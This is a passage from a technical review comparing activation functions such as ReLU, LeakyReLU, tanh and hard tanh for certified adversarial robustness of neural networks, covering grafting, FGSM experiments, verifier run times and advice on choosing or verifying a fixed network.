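Grafting raised certified accuracy by 14.9 points for ReLU, 5.9 for tanh and 1.6 for sigmoid. Ordinary accuracy fell by 7.0 points for ReLU and by between 2.0 and 2.5 for the other two. ReLU had the most room for improvement, because the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy was 26 points, compared with 12 for tanh and 9 for sigmoid. Han and Kim didn't tune the method for sigmoid or tanh. The gain for sigmoid is only 16 images, and a different random seed might change the result by more than that.

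The run times suggest that the sigmoid and tanh figures could be higher. If αβ-CROWN had run for 300 seconds on every image that neither the attack nor the verifier settled, the average time would have been about 55 seconds for sigmoid and about 69 for tanh. The reported averages are 1.32 and 10.29 seconds, so the verifier must have stopped early on most of these images. Either it found counterexamples that the first attack had missed, or it stopped without using the time available for splitting.

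The training method made a larger difference than the activation function. Replacing ReLU with sigmoid raised certified accuracy by 4.8 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 18. The same network reached 58.3% certified accuracy and 71.0% ordinary accuracy with ReLU and the best certified training method in the paper. Training took 184 minutes with that method, compared with 39 for grafting.

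Network size also affects what can be proved. A larger ReLU network had 74.0% accuracy under attack but only 1.5% certified accuracy. Grafting raised certified accuracy to 46.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.3%.

### Eleven functions under attack

In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) compared more functions but did not prove robustness for any of them. They trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with eleven activation functions and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 8/255. The eleven do not include LeakyReLU, ELU, sigmoid or tanh, but they include two close relatives, hard tanh and CELU (the continuously differentiable variant of ELU).

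The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by accuracy under attack. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. "Steps" is the number of steps used to construct each adversarial example for training.

| Training | ReLU | CELU | Hard tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs, fixed learning rate | 77.08 / 67.96 | 82.61 / 42.02 | 72.56 / 58.54 |
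| 200 epochs, decreasing learning rate | 80.90 / 50.67 | 77.85 / 57.64 | 69.22 / 47.55 |
| 100 epochs, 7 steps | 79.37 / 49.88 | 73.82 / 56.70 | 59.18 / 59.09 |
| 100 epochs, 14 steps | 76.69 / 54.94 | 74.19 / 63.86 | 60.33 / 55.02 |
| 100 epochs, 21 steps | 74.37 / 54.36 | 76.87 / 61.35 | 61.09 / 55.15 |

ReLU's accuracy under attack is 26 points higher than CELU's in the first row and lower in all the others. Dang and colleagues conclude that ReLU is usually best for keeping both kinds of accuracy high, but a ranking this sensitive to the training settings is weak evidence about the functions themselves.

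The attack is also weak. FGSM takes a single step, and the researchers added random noise to the test images, which can disrupt the attack's chosen changes. In the third row, the attack lowered hard tanh's accuracy by only 0.09 points. Gradient masking is a plausible explanation, because hard tanh has slope 0 outside [−1, 1]. A verifier might prove far fewer images robust than the accuracy under attack suggests.

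### Little evidence for LeakyReLU and ELU

There seem to be no certified results on matched networks for ELU, and almost none for LeakyReLU. The closest study is *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which compares ReLU, LeakyReLU and GELU across many layouts for two aircraft collision-avoidance tasks. ReLU was clearly and consistently better, contrary to earlier findings. The paper attributes this to learning rather than proof, because the correct advice is constant over large regions and changes abruptly between them, which suits ReLU's flat branch better than LeakyReLU's slope. The earlier work had tested only one layout, designed for a different kind of output, so the paper describes the effect as strongly dependent on architecture and task.

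*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) includes proofs for a LeakyReLU network, but it compares verification methods rather than activation functions. Its method bounds some groups of neurons jointly instead of one at a time. With it, the verifier Marabou solved 245 of 272 queries on networks with ReLU, LeakyReLU and two other piecewise-linear functions, up from 156. Applying joint bounds everywhere took so long that Marabou solved only 40. The LeakyReLU network accounted for 36 queries, all about one image of a digit, so the experiment is too small to show how LeakyReLU compares with ReLU.

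### Replacing a curved function

The exact star-set method of Antal and colleagues can verify a network that uses hard tanh, but the proof may not hold for the same network with tanh. The two functions differ most at 1 and −1, by 1 − 0.762 = 0.238, which is enough to invalidate a proof. Suppose a classifier with activation function f assigns the first of two labels when f(x) is above 0.85 and the second otherwise, and the inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1. Hard tanh is at least 0.9 on this range, so every input gets the first label. Tanh is at most 0.801 there, so the real network gives every input the second label.

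The example network shows how a proof can allow for the difference between tanh and hard tanh. With hard tanh, the network's output is at most 2. Each of the two neurons may be off by up to 0.238, so the output with tanh is at most 2.477, which just proves y ≤ 2.5. In a deeper network, the allowance soon becomes too large. If 100 such neurons feed the next one through weights of 0.1, its pre-activation may be off by 2.38, which is more than the width of hard tanh's sloping section. The allowance is smaller when inputs stay within a small range, since the two functions differ by at most 0.0003 between −0.1 and 0.1.

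Enclosing tanh between two piecewise-linear functions is safer than replacing it with one. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) does this for every neuron and turns the result into two ReLU networks, one always above the original and one always below it. If a ReLU verifier proves that the lower network's score difference stays positive, the original's does too. For a tanh network with three layers of 12 neurons, ten segments per function made both enclosing networks nearly indistinguishable from the original. The verifier has more cases to check, however, because each neuron has up to ten linear pieces instead of ReLU's two.

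Retraining with the substitute removes the problem, because the verified network is then the one in use. However, retraining may reduce accuracy. Hard tanh had the lowest ordinary accuracy of all eleven functions in each of the five settings that Dang and colleagues tried, although they didn't test tanh itself. But in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), replacing GELU with LeakyReLU in an already modified version of the language model GPT-2 had essentially no effect on how well it predicted text. That paper's robustness proofs are for a much smaller model with about 8,000 parameters.

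### Choosing a function, or working with a fixed one

ReLU is a sensible default for designers who have not yet chosen an activation function. It has the widest support among verifiers, and in Han and Kim's experiments it had the best certified accuracy when networks were trained for provable robustness. LeakyReLU is a reasonable alternative if it trains better on the task and the chosen verifier supports it. If neurons must have bounded outputs, hard tanh provides them and still allows exact analysis. ELU, sigmoid and tanh are worth choosing only if they are clearly more accurate, because fewer verifiers support them. With any of these functions, designers should train several networks with different seeds and compare their certified accuracy using the verifier intended for the final proof. Maleki and Adibi warn that certified accuracy can drop simply because training and verification use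 different kinds of bounds.

If the network is already fixed, the only choice left is how to verify it. A proof from any one sound verifier is enough, so it makes sense to run a fast verifier first and a slower one on the images that remain. In the digit example from Maleki and Adibi, this reduced the total time from 156 minutes to 72 and proved robustness for more images. Combining verifiers of similar strength can also help. On ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, König found that Neurify solved 915 queries and VeriNet 841 with an hour per query, while running both for half an hour each per query solved 963. For an ELU network, SLiR is one of the few options. If too many images remain undecided and the owners can accept a modified network, they can try grafting, but they then have to measure the modified network's ordinary accuracy.
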